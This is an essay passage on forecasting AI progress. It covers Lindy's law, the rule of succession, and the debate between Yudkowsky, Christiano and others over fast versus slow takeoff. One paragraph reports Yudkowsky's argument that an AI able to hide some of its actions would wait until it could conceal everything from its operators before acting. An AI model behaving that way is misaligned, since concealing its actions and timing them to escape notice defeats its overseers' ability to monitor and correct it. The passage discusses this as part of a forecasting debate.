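Critics of extrapolation object that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive when the current one stalls. Defenders reply that forecasters can name only some of the sources of progress, so they tend to overestimate the obstacles. The "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and funding collapsed, are hard to see in a chart of how well computers played chess. But other trends do break, and a 2009 forecast that extended Spain's earlier economic growth would have been badly wrong.

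One way to estimate the risk is Lindy's law, which Astral Codex Ten recommends for trends whose causes we don't understand. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in its lifetime. The trend will end within y years only if it has already used up more than T/(T + y) of that lifetime, so:

chance of ending within y years = y/(T + y)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven. The average remaining time is infinite, because a few trends would last extraordinarily long.

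Astral Codex Ten's figure of seven years comes from starting the AI trend in 2019. If the trend started in 2024, when progress sped up, the chance of it ending within two years would be 50%. If it started in 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests, the chance would be 12.5%. The formula also treats any change in the trend, including a further acceleration, as its end. The post's author says he doesn't know what it even means to assume this distribution of lifetimes for AI.

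The assumption that today is a random moment is also doubtful, because people can often already see trouble when they ask whether a trend will end. The trend in accelerator energy had lasted 54 years by 1986, so the formula would have given it only about an 8% chance of ending within five years, but the soaring cost of new machines was a better warning.

The rule of succession counts successful transitions instead of years. Suppose each new technology has the same unknown chance p of arriving on time, that each arrival is independent of the others, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next m will also succeed is:

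∫ p^(n+m) dp / ∫ p^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After four technologies have arrived on time, the chance that the next one also does is 5/6, and the chance that the next three all do is 5/8. Even after a long record of success, there is therefore a substantial chance of failure within a few generations.

The estimated chance that the next technology arrives on time depends on how an analyst divides up the history. Someone who counted eight smaller successes in the same record would estimate 90% for the next one. The estimate also depends on how the analyst chose the field. If every technology had an independent 50% chance of arriving on time, one field in 16 would have four successes in a row. An analyst who studied only those fields would estimate 83% for the next technology, though the true chance was 50%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A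 field can spend more on a technology that is late, but one funding cut can stop several at once.

Lindy's law and the rule of succession are almost the same calculation, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. If technologies arrive at regular intervals, Lindy's law gives a trend with n past successes an n/(n + m) chance of lasting through the next m, while the rule of succession gives it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With four past successes and three more needed, the results are 57% and 62.5%. Both methods calculate the odds from the length of the past record, without using any information about what the next technology might be. Data on data-centre construction, research spending or a promising new training method should change those odds.

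### Where the sides part

Part of the disagreement is about which measure matters. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes for, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all of their scientists' intellectual work.

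In the fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes. It then achieves centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. In the slow view, AI must also automate physical work, such as making chips, before it can improve itself so quickly. Physical technology would speed up earlier than in the fast view, but the world could still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. A chart of AI capability could rise smoothly even in the fast view, so we can't use a smooth chart to tell which view is right.

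The sides also disagree about whether AI's effects could jump when its steadily improving capabilities cross a threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although the rate of improvement hasn't changed.

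An AI's strategy could also create a threshold. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because its operators would notice the rest, but that it might act at once if it could hide everything. A small gain in its ability to hide its actions would then cause a large change in its behaviour.

People can also create thresholds by holding back a technology that already works. Christiano says a fast takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day change their minds.

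AI could change the economy gradually even if each use of it becomes practical only at some threshold of ability. Translation, bookkeeping and drug design, for example, might each have a different threshold. If there are many such uses and each supplies a small share of the total value, no single one would cause an abrupt change. This is close to what Hanson and Christiano expect.

Yudkowsky expects one general ability to matter far more than all these separate uses. If a single threshold accounted for 90% of AI's eventual impact, the effective number of jumps would be at most 1/0.9², or about 1.2, however many smaller uses came first. The smooth growth beforehand would look the same whether or not such a threshold lay ahead.
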